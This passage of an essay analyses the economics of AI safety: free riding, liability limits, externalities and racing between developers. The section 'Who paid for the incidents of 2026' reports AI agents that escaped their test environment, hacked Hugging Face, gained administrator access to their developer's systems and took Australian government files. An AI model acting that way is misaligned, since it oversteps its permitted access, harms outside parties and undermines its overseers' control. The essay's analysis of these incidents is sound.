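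Together, the companies would be better off by 4 if the provider did the extra work. The clients would be willing to compensate the provider, but each negotiates its own fee, and only after the provider has invested. This is the free-rider problem within a supply chain. In Tsoy's model, the shortfall is worse when clients pay by usage instead of a fixed subscription, because usage fees discourage use and leave the provider with a smaller share of the gain.

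In this example, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it, since each client reaches 10 either way. Underinvestment can reduce safety when the provider does so much that the clients add nothing, because the final level then depends on the provider alone. The provider may still invest too little in that case, but it may also invest more than would maximise industry profit, since each client's fee reflects what it would lose by falling behind its rivals.

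Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data increase. The model works because clients suffer from accidents and know what prevention is worth to them. Neither condition would hold for an engineered pandemic, whose victims would mostly be strangers to the client. The model also has only one provider, whereas frontier developers compete. Tsoy argues informally that more providers would lower fees without changing investment, as long as clients found it costly to switch.

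### When a weak rule lowers safety

Rules can change this division of labour for the worse. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a generalist that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for one use. The companies first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then brings the system to safety level x, and the specialist raises it to y. In the simplest version, revenue equals y, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. With an equal split, the profits are:

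Generalist: y/2 − x²

Specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

The outcome depends on which company has to meet a minimum standard:

| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety after the generalist's work | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

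Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives. The generalist contributes 0.25 of its own because it would do worse by investing nothing and taking half the revenue from a product at 0.25. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop investing. The specialist must then provide all the safety itself or abandon the product, and it still earns just enough to continue. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the companies choose a new split once they know the rule, and the final level is again 0.49.

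The fall is small in this example but grows with the generalist's share of revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some rule slightly below the unregulated level will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some. A rule at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

A rule that requires both companies to do more safety work can leave both better off, as in the last column. Without a rule, the specialist would break a promise to do more when its turn came. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

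Weak rules never backfire in Tsoy's model, unlike in the model of Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy attributes the difference to their cost function and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Judging by the equations, the cost function seems to matter most. Clients in Tsoy's model aim for a certain level of safety, such as the 10 in the example, and fill whatever gap the provider leaves, so a legal minimum below that level changes nothing. In the other model, the specialist has no such target and adds a fixed amount, so the generalist can leave the work to the specialist only when a rule forces the specialist to do more.

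The timing of bargaining also matters, especially for stricter rules. A generalist that has already agreed its share of the revenue doesn't have to compensate the specialist for extra work. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains after investing, so a client pays a lower fee if the provider leaves it more work.

Each assumption could be right for some kinds of work. A travel agency can collect examples of bad legal advice and train its chatbot on them, whatever the provider has done. It probably can't remove a model's knowledge of pathogens if it only has access through the provider's servers. For such dangers, clients can't make up for a provider that does too little.

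### Research that improves both safety and capability

Research spillovers are benefits that reach others who copy or build on a result. Trout reports that economists find them more often with intangible assets, such as algorithms, than with other assets. AI safety research produces mostly intangible results, and the company doing it pays before anyone knows whether it will succeed. These are reasons to expect the company to capture only a small share of the benefits, but they don't measure that share, which is likely to vary a great deal between projects.

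Trout suspects that companies undersupply safety research that would require a scientific breakthrough, as opposed to small improvements to established techniques. Companies have extensively refined one established technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It has an obvious commercial use because it makes models more helpful as well as less harmful. Designing systems with mathematical guarantees of safety is much further from a product. Trout sees a role for public grants in supporting such exploratory work, and perhaps for insurers that fund shared research.

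Capability and safety are often hard to separate. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can work on some safety measures, such as tools that detect harmful content, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms, without making models more powerful. They think alignment research (getting models to do what people intend), greater reliability, and methods for supervising advanced systems are more closely tied to capability. Better interpretability, for instance, could improve oversight and also make riskier applications possible.

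The commercial return raises the developer's captured share, so it seems to solve the problem of underinvestment. But it also affects which research the developer chooses. Imagine two projects that cost 10 each:

| | Better supervision of a commercial model | Proof that a new design is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial benefit to the developer | 15 | 2 |
| Safety benefit to others | 20 | 60 |
| Captured share | 43% | 3% |
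| Developer's profit | 5 | −8 |

The developer funds the first project, although the second would do more good. If the first also speeds up a dangerous capability that costs outsiders 30, society loses 5 overall, but the developer still makes its profit of 5. A project with a high captured share may therefore not be worth doing if it also causes harm.

When safety research is profitable, a developer also has a reason to keep the results to itself, because publishing them would improve its rivals' products as well as their safety. Companies may therefore be least willing to share the research they are willing to fund. Some may also describe capabilities work as safety work, a practice known as "safety-washing", which makes it hard to tell from a company's stated safety spending how much protection outsiders receive.

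## Harms and benefits that fall outside the firm

An AI developer that neglects safety usually creates the danger itself, by training and deploying a model, whereas a government that neglects asteroid defence fails to protect people from a danger that would exist anyway. The contrast isn't perfect, since governments also build nuclear weapons, and if one developer gives up a model, a rival might soon build it. But people generally blame a government for providing too little protection and a developer for doing harm.

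As with the smoking factory, the difference affects who should pay. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, arguing in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

The developer's incentive to prevent harm still depends on how much of the harm it bears. A court or legislature can increase that share by making the developer pay, but a government can't charge people who are not yet born for asteroid defence.

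### What makes a developer bear the harm it causes

The most direct way to make a developer pay for the harm it causes others is through damages. To collect them, victims must find out who harmed them and show that the developer is legally responsible, and the developer must have the money. Insurance may cover small accidents, but Trout is nearly certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single claim. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophes from advanced AI.

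A developer can also lose customers, for example when its models hallucinate. Trout infers from the economic literature that liability matters less when accidents hurt customers than when they hurt third parties, who have no purchases to withhold. Customers may still leave a company that has harmed third parties, but how many leave will depend on publicity as well as the size of the harm.

Shareholders lose money when an accident lowers the value of the company, but they can't lose more than their shares are worth. An accident that does ten times as much damage as the company could pay for therefore costs them no more than one that does just enough damage to bankrupt it.

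Regulators can require precautions before anyone is hurt, so it matters less whether the company could pay for the harm afterwards. But they can act only within the law, and often only within their own borders. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most initiatives to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Major developers later signed an agreement at the White House to develop AI responsibly, but it is not binding, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

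### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause. Any damages beyond the value of its assets don't deter it further. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who may cause an accident. A liability of $100,000 deters this person no more than one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

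Let x be the cost of precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident once those precautions are in place, L the harm the accident would do, and y the company's assets. The best level of precaution for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. If it cares only about its average gain or loss, it minimises

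x + p(x) × min(L, y)

where min(L, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if victims can reach only $100 billion of the developer's assets, the precaution saves the developer only $0.5 billion in expected liability, so the developer declines. The developer would need $200 billion of reachable assets to break even.

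The result is less stark under a negligence rule, which makes the company pay only if it took too little care. If a court would accept the precaution as sufficient, the developer that buys it escapes liability altogether:

| Billions of dollars | Society | Developer under strict liability | Developer under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss with the precaution | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
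| Saving | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Saving after paying for the precaution | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under negligence, a developer with exactly $100 billion is indifferent to buying the precaution, and one with slightly more buys it. Shavell proves more generally that companies start to take the right amount of care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. This advantage of negligence depends on the court knowing which precautions were reasonable, which may be difficult with a technology that its developers are still learning to control.

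Neither rule reliably stops a developer from starting a project that is too dangerous even with the precaution. Suppose the project is worth $3 billion to the developer and nothing to anyone else. The precaution costs $1 billion and still leaves $2.5 billion in expected harm, so the project would cost society $3.5 billion and should not go ahead. But the developer expects to pay only $1 billion under either rule, so it expects a $2 billion profit. Under negligence, even a company with unlimited assets would go ahead, because it owes nothing once it has taken enough care.

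Such a company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because in this example four fifths of the premium for full cover would pay for harm that the company would never have to pay for itself. The risk of bankruptcy does give the developer some reason to take the precaution, since a disaster would take everything it has, including the money it saved by skipping the precaution. Trout reports this argument from later research, but the effect is small when disasters are rare. Here it lowers the effective cost of the precaution by only $5 million.

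Trout also reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental liability. Whether the effect applies to AI developers depends on the size of the disaster. He considers a bill of $20 billion, about the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could have paid, but many start-ups probably could not have. He is less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

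Victims of an AI disaster might be able to collect less than the developer's valuation. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but its assets were probably mostly intangible, such as its algorithms, its brand and the skills of staff who could leave. Much of that value could disappear after a disaster.

Trout concludes that other distortions, including competition, probably matter at least as much. He suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He also points out that the simple model ignores future profits. A company that expects large profits would lose more than its present assets in bankruptcy, so it has more reason to be careful. But the $20 billion reflects what insurers can cover. A catastrophe could cost far more, and a $500 billion one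 could exceed the assets of even the largest developers.

### Who paid for the incidents of 2026

The accidents that developers disclosed in 2026 did far too little damage to bankrupt a large company, but much of that damage fell on outsiders.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the attacker and believed the attacker was looking for solutions to the test. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests.

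In 2025, Trout had used a more serious version of this event to illustrate a catastrophic accident that harms third parties. In his example, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, but it had to investigate the attack and deal with the consequences. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. OpenAI then worked with Hugging Face to resolve the breach.

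In September, the non-profit group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face's systems. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST accused the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". Hugging Face is not involved in the suit. According to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*, LASST claims that it was itself harmed because it had to divert resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. It wants a court to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and order the company to change its practices. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

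Florida's attorney general also asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports. California then sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. The state seeks changes to OpenAI's practices and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every proven violation. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

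The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for a company of this size. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled its users, and counting one violation for each of a million users would bring the total to $5 billion. Neither figure measures the harm to Hugging Face, and the penalties would go to public funds.

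Victims also have to know about an incident to seek compensation. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the 80 incidents when the state sued. If all 80 had been equally harmful and outsiders knew about only those 27, a developer that fully compensated every known victim would still pay for only about a third of the harm. The incidents were not equally harmful, though, and a developer can lose control of an agent without the agent successfully attacking anyone.

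Even the Australian government had little legal basis for making OpenAI pay after one of the company's agents obtained private government files. The agent was collecting public health data in June when it accessed three government websites and took the files, which contained general data from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, OpenAI did not detect this until August and told the government only in September, through a low-level public email inbox. The company says it has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' health records.

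The agent broke no current Australian law. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI will probably face no penalty. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament. The government had to deal with the breach and order a rapid review at Australian taxpayers' expense.

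The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor but accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include a regulator with the power to impose large penalties, compulsory reporting of incidents, and possibly a new crime of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting, and had acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary. This account comes from ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters. A minor accident may therefore be expensive for developers if it leads to stricter rules, but those rules would not recover the cost of the accident itself.

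Anthropic and Google disclosed unauthorised access during their own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face. Meta has also acknowledged that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Other companies' experiments put the owners of those systems at risk. California's suit names only OpenAI, although the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

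OpenAI did suffer some losses. It worked with outside security advisers, tightened its test environments, held back a new model, and now has to defend itself in court. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI would therefore have reason to contain its agents even if it cared nothing about outsiders. But its losses depend on what its agents do to its own systems, and on publicity and politics, so they may not reflect the harm it does to other people.

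### Too little AI and too little safety

Developers also create benefits they can't charge for. Bengio and colleagues describe useful applications of AI in healthcare, scientific research and education. If a researcher uses a model to find a better treatment, the patients who benefit may never pay the developer anything.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2004) concluded that producers in the United States captured only a "minuscule fraction" of the benefits to society from technological progress between 1948 and 2001, and that most went to consumers. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of his research, puts the innovators' share at about 2.2 per cent. They captured around 7 per cent at first, but their advantage wore off over time.

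Some of this benefit goes to paying customers through lower prices or better products, so not all of it is an externality in Pigou's sense. The customers' share still affects the innovator in a similar way to an externality, because the innovator can't profit from a benefit it can't charge for.

Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business over half a century, and a small group of AI developers might keep more. But investors can overestimate that share. Between 1995 and 2000, technology companies gained about $6 trillion in market value. In one example, Nordhaus calculated that the companies would have had to keep 90 per cent of the benefits of very rapid productivity growth to justify such an increase. Investors in AI could similarly overestimate the developers' share, even if they correctly predict how much the technology will benefit society.

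If developers capture only a small share of the benefits of AI, they may produce too little AI as well as too little safety. Suppose a developer captures 20 per cent of the benefit of making its models more capable, and 4 per cent of the benefit of protecting strangers from them. If it spends on each until the last dollar returns only $1 to the firm, that dollar produces $5 of benefit for the world when spent on capability and $25 when spent on safety. The world would gain from more spending on both, but it would also gain $20 if the developer moved a dollar from capability to safety.

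Suppose that the last dollar spent on capability also causes $7 of expected harm to outsiders. That dollar then leaves the world $2 worse off, so the developer is spending too much on capability. Whether there is too much AI or too little therefore depends on how its unpaid benefits compare with its unpaid harms, which nobody has measured well. The claim that developers neglect safety is about how they divide their work between safety and capability. This claim is true in both versions of the example because the developer captures a smaller share of the benefit from safety than from capability. It could be false for work that customers pay for, such as making a model more reliable.

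Delay is harder to assess because it protects outsiders but also withholds benefits from them. If holding a model back for a month deprives the developer of 1 unit of value and outsiders of 4, the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5 units of harm.

Some people conclude that developers should not have to pay for all the harm they cause, because they can't collect payment for all the good they do. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, compares this view with an alternative, which is to make developers pay for harm and subsidise innovation separately. Here is an example in which a developer can build one of two versions of a product:

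| | Standard version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12 | 12 |
| Cost of development | 10 | 11 |
| Unpaid benefit to others | 30 | 30 |
| Harm to others | 5 | 1 |
| Net benefit to society | 27 | 30 |
| Developer's profit if it pays for no harm | 2 | 1 |
| Developer's profit if it pays for all harm | −3 | 0 |
| Developer's profit if it pays for all harm and receives a subsidy of 5 | 2 | 5 |

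If the developer pays for no harm, it builds the standard version, although the safer one is better for society. If it pays for all harm, it has no reason to build either, because the safer version only breaks even, and society may lose a product worth 30. If it pays for all harm and also receives the subsidy, it builds the safer version.

Excusing a developer from paying for harm is also a subsidy. In this example, it is worth 5 to a developer that builds the standard version and 1 to a developer that builds the safer one, so the more dangerous product gets the larger subsidy.

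## The objection that developers share the worst risks

Human extinction would kill an AI developer's owners and staff along with everyone else, whereas the owner of a polluting factory can avoid its pollution by living upwind. A developer that understood this would have a strong reason to prevent extinction, even without pressure from courts or regulators.

Matthew Barnett, a frequent contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, made this objection in a June 2024 comment on Barnes (2024), *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for donors that compares AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers. Barnett agreed that AI has negative externalities, but thought the same of any technology. He doubted that developers have an incentive to race dangerously "if they are fully rational and informed of all relevant facts", because they would share an existential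 risk with everyone else. He thought the main problem was ignorance. Nobody can easily predict what AI will do after decades of wide use, so developers may act unwisely without meaning to gain at other people's expense.

If Barnett is right, externalities may explain harms like the attack on Hugging Face but not the worst risks. But sharing a danger evidently doesn't guarantee a careful response to it. A global catastrophe would kill a government's own voters too, yet on Shulman and Thornley's figures the United States spends too little to protect them.

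### Bearing part of the loss

A developer that shares a harm bears only part of it. Suppose an executive expects to gain $1 billion personally from a project that has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The executive values staying alive at $10 billion, about a thousand times the official figure for an American life. The executive's expected personal loss is $100 million, so the executive goes ahead, and would at any risk below 10 per cent. If the other 8 billion people value their lives at only $1 million each, their combined expected loss is $80 trillion.

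The project may still be worthwhile, because other people may gain from it too. If a life is valued at $1 million, a 1 per cent risk of death costs each of them $10,000. They would need to gain at least that much on average, and the executive has no reason to check whether they do.

An executive doesn't have to be completely selfish to take such a risk. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far. This person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is an existential threat, and cares a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about their own career. To them, the expected loss from deploying is therefore worth less than a tenth of their career. If they would lose more than that by calling off the project, they have a reason to continue.

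The deterrent is also weaker because the disaster may come decades after the decision, when the decider has already enjoyed most of the benefits. And if somebody else would deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, the deterrent is weaker because the decider adds little to the danger by going first.

Danger from other developers can also reduce the value of being careful. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that a purely selfish person should treat extinction like any other cause of death. If this person has a 1 per cent chance each year of dying from something else, the paper's formula gives a remaining life expectancy of about 100 years with no risk of extinction, 50 years with a 1 per cent annual risk, and 34 years with a 2 per cent annual risk.

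If one developer creates a percentage point of extinction risk and nobody else creates any, that developer would gain 50 years of expected life by removing it. If a rival creates another point that the developer can't remove, removing its own point gains only 16 years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that, in general, a greater threat of extinction gives people less incentive to prevent it. The example supports that conclusion when a measure removes only part of the danger, but someone who could remove all of it would gain more from removing 2 points than 1.

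### How much risk a selfish person would accept

Shared risk would still deter developers if no plausible gain could make up for even a small chance of death. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which became a journal article in 2024, studied how much existential risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a yearly probability, δ, of killing everyone. The size of the population cancels out of the equations, because each person receives the same growth and faces the same danger. A benevolent planner and a selfish person with an average share of the gains would therefore make the same choice, which is to keep using AI as long as

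δ × v ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. If δ is 1 per cent, another year of AI does harm equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption but raises consumption by 10 per cent, so it is worth having. If δ is 2 per cent, the harm is equivalent to losing 12 per cent, which exceeds the gain, so the best choice is to stop immediately.

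With δ at 1 per cent, people should continue until v reaches 10. This value rises as they grow richer, because they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on their risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. If γ is 1, they should continue for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction reaches 33 per cent. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when that risk has reached 4 per cent.

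Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt AI, and it also lets AI lengthen lives. His equation would equally describe a selfish person who discounts the future by 1 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of dying. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting, compared with ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year:

| What AI brings if people survive | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
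|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Jones considers γ of 1 or less unappealing, since it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. With γ at 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies only a small risk, which gives the objection some support. The owners of AI companies are already rich, so they should be especially careful. By Jones's formula with γ at 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average has a v of 69, and should refuse 10 per cent more consumption if it comes with more than about a 0.14 per cent chance of death.

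Longer life doesn't lose its appeal in the same way. In the bottom row, even a cautious person accepts a risk of more than one in four. Barnett's other writing fits this pattern. In April 2024, he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that he probably wouldn't cure ageing if doing so raised the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, but that speeding up AI was plausibly much better than delaying it, given the risks he considered realistic. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases his case largely on benefits to billions of people alive today, including faster progress in medicine. A developer who agreed with him could understand the danger and expect to share it, yet still choose to develop AI quickly.

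People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Someone with a γ of 1.01 would accept a 35 per cent risk of extinction for faster growth, about eighteen times the risk that someone with a γ of 3 would accept. If the first person runs an AI company, the second is exposed to a risk the first chose. This is an externality even though both know the same facts and would benefit equally.

A developer that ignores future people may take too much risk or too little, depending on how much AI improves health. When Jones gave future people more weight and kept γ at 2, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But when he assumed that AI would also halve the death rate, the extra weight raised the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too.

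### Disasters that spare the owners

Jones assumes that everyone faces the same chance of death. This is true of extinction, but the people who cause a lesser disaster can escape harm.

Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic that kills one person in ten. The expected number of deaths is 8 million, and the average person's risk of dying is 1 in 1,000. An owner with a remote house and early access to a vaccine might cut their own risk to 1 in 10,000. The owner's company could be ruined, but it can't lose more than its assets. Although the expected harm is enormous, sharing the risk gives this owner much less reason for caution than a danger of extinction would.

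### When rivals would slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether competing firms would restrain themselves if a disaster would ruin them all. They wrote soon after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities.

In the model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, representing alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g, which is a fraction of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Since the firms care only about profits, any restraint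 comes from the loss they share.

A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose development at full speed adds 16 per cent a year to a firm's profits and takes 6 per cent a year from its rival's. If both firms develop at full speed, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If safety advances at half that speed and both firms slow down to match it, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year without any danger.

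Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing by an effective hazard, λ. This is the constant yearly risk that would make a race starting from the safety threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk. Let α be the growth in profits from a firm's own progress, β the loss from its rival's, and r the rate at which firms discount future profits. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the two paths are worth

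Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is therefore worth more to both firms if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

In the example, the right-hand side is half of 10 per cent, so the effective hazard must exceed 5 per cent a year, which is the growth the firms give up by slowing down together.

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which neither firm can gain by departing alone. Here are the results with a discount rate of 15 per cent:

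| Effective hazard per year | Racing, in years of current profit | Pacing, in years of current profit | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Either |
| 9% | 7.1 | 10 | Pacing, but not unrestricted racing |

At a hazard of 2 per cent, either firm would do better by racing whatever the other did, so an agreement to pace forever would collapse. At 6 per cent, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither would slow down alone, because it would give up half of the 16 per cent it gains from its own progress, or 8 per cent a year, to avoid a 6 per cent hazard. Above 8 per cent, even a firm that expects its rival to keep racing can gain by slowing down for a while, so racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium.

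In the middle case, each firm does best by pacing if it expects its rival to pace, and by racing if it doesn't. The firms may therefore know that they share a serious danger and race anyway, because each expects the other to. This differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma over the filtering method, in which each developer did best by standing aside whatever the others did.

In this example, self-interest restrains the firms only when the danger is very high. A hazard of 5 per cent a year means about a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. At 4 per cent a year, or about 33 per cent over ten years, the firms would still rather race. Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over the next century, spread evenly, is only about 0.1 per cent a year. Owners usually care about their lives as well as their profits, which would make them more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh note that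 firms would also find it easier to pace if they counted any of the losses to society.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing more attractive, because the firms give up less growth. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, pacing would be the better choice for both firms once the hazard exceeded 2 per cent a year. But the firms in the model can't pay to speed up safety progress, so the model can show whether shared danger would make them delay, but not whether it would make them fund safety research.

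If AI capabilities start far ahead of safety, the more advanced firm may keep racing even under the strategy that leads to pacing from other starting points. It would give up growth by pausing and still be exposed to danger until safety caught up.

### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

A developer can use a more capable model internally before the public knows about it. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up during the delay gets ahead before its rival can respond. The rival may then start racing too, but it can no longer close the gap.

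Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and the other numbers are as before. At a hazard of 6 per cent a year, by their formulas, the firms can sustain pacing if the delay is at most about 3.9 years. The limit falls to about 1.8 years at 5.5 per cent and to four months at 5.1 per cent. If the shared hazard is only slightly above the minimum for cooperation, even a short period of secrecy can make cheating worthwhile.

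The limit disappears once the hazard reaches 8 per cent, because pacing is then better even if the rival races. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator of AI models such as METR. Each firm gives up the chance of a secret lead in exchange for its rival doing the same.

### Ignorance and disagreement

Unlike the two firms in the model, real developers don't know how dangerous racing is. Shared self-interest doesn't resolve this part of Barnett's objection, because a firm that believes the hazard is 2 per cent will race even if the true figure is 9 per cent.

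Estimates of the danger vary widely, and they don't all refer to the same outcome. Barnett has estimated a chance of around 1 per cent that intelligent life dies out completely this century. His figure seems to exclude a future in which AI systems outlive humanity, so it isn't directly comparable with Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for existential catastrophe from AI.

Disagreement makes a dangerous release more likely when any one developer can act alone. Suppose that releasing a model would do the world 1 unit of net harm. Each developer's estimate of the effect is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. All the developers care equally about everyone, and each will release the model if it estimates a net benefit. A single developer would release it about 16 per cent of the time. If five developers make independent estimates, the chance that at least one releases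 it is 58 per cent.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. The most optimistic developer acts first, and the caution of the other four makes no difference. Making developers pay for harm wouldn't help in this example, because each already counts all the harm it expects. If the five averaged their estimates before deciding, they would release the model only about 1 per cent of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice because developers read the same research and use similar methods, so they often make the same mistakes.

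An externality can also cause ignorance when a developer would have to pay to find out about a danger but most of the benefit would go to others. Suppose a developer expects to earn 100 from a new model if it is safe, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that it is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cost the developer 50 and everyone else 1,000. A test costing 10 would show whether the model is dangerous. The test would save the developer only 5 on average, so a rational developer skips it and releases the model without knowing whether it is safe, although the average saving across everyone, including the developer, would be 105.

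Barnett argues that the two problems call for different remedies. If developers impose large costs on others that the benefits don't outweigh, the answer could be a tax on AI development or regulation with a similar effect. If nobody knows what AI will do, it is more plausibly research into how the technology will develop. But a developer can have both problems at once. In the next example, a project would earn a developer 10 and has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs 2,000, of which the developer itself would lose 100. The developer mistakenly believes that the chance is 0.1 per cent. The table gives the loss it expects:

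| | Bears only its own loss of 100 | Bears the whole loss of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the risk is 0.1% | 0.1, so it goes ahead | 2, so it goes ahead |
| Knows the risk is 2% | 2, so it goes ahead | 40, so it stops |

Better information doesn't stop a developer from taking the risk if others bear most of the loss, and neither does making the developer responsible for the whole loss if it still underestimates the risk.

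A regulator could correct for the developer's mistaken belief by charging it 40 in advance or forbidding the project. If the danger is extinction, the developer would have to pay in advance, since nobody would be left to claim damages. But the regulator would need a better estimate of the risk than the developer has, and much of the evidence comes from testing models that the developer controls access to.

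## Competition between developers as a separate cause

A developer may know how dangerous its next model is, want to delay it, and still release it on time because a rival would take its customers during the delay. This motive differs from free riding on others' safety research and from ignoring harm to outsiders, because a company with no competitors could still do either.

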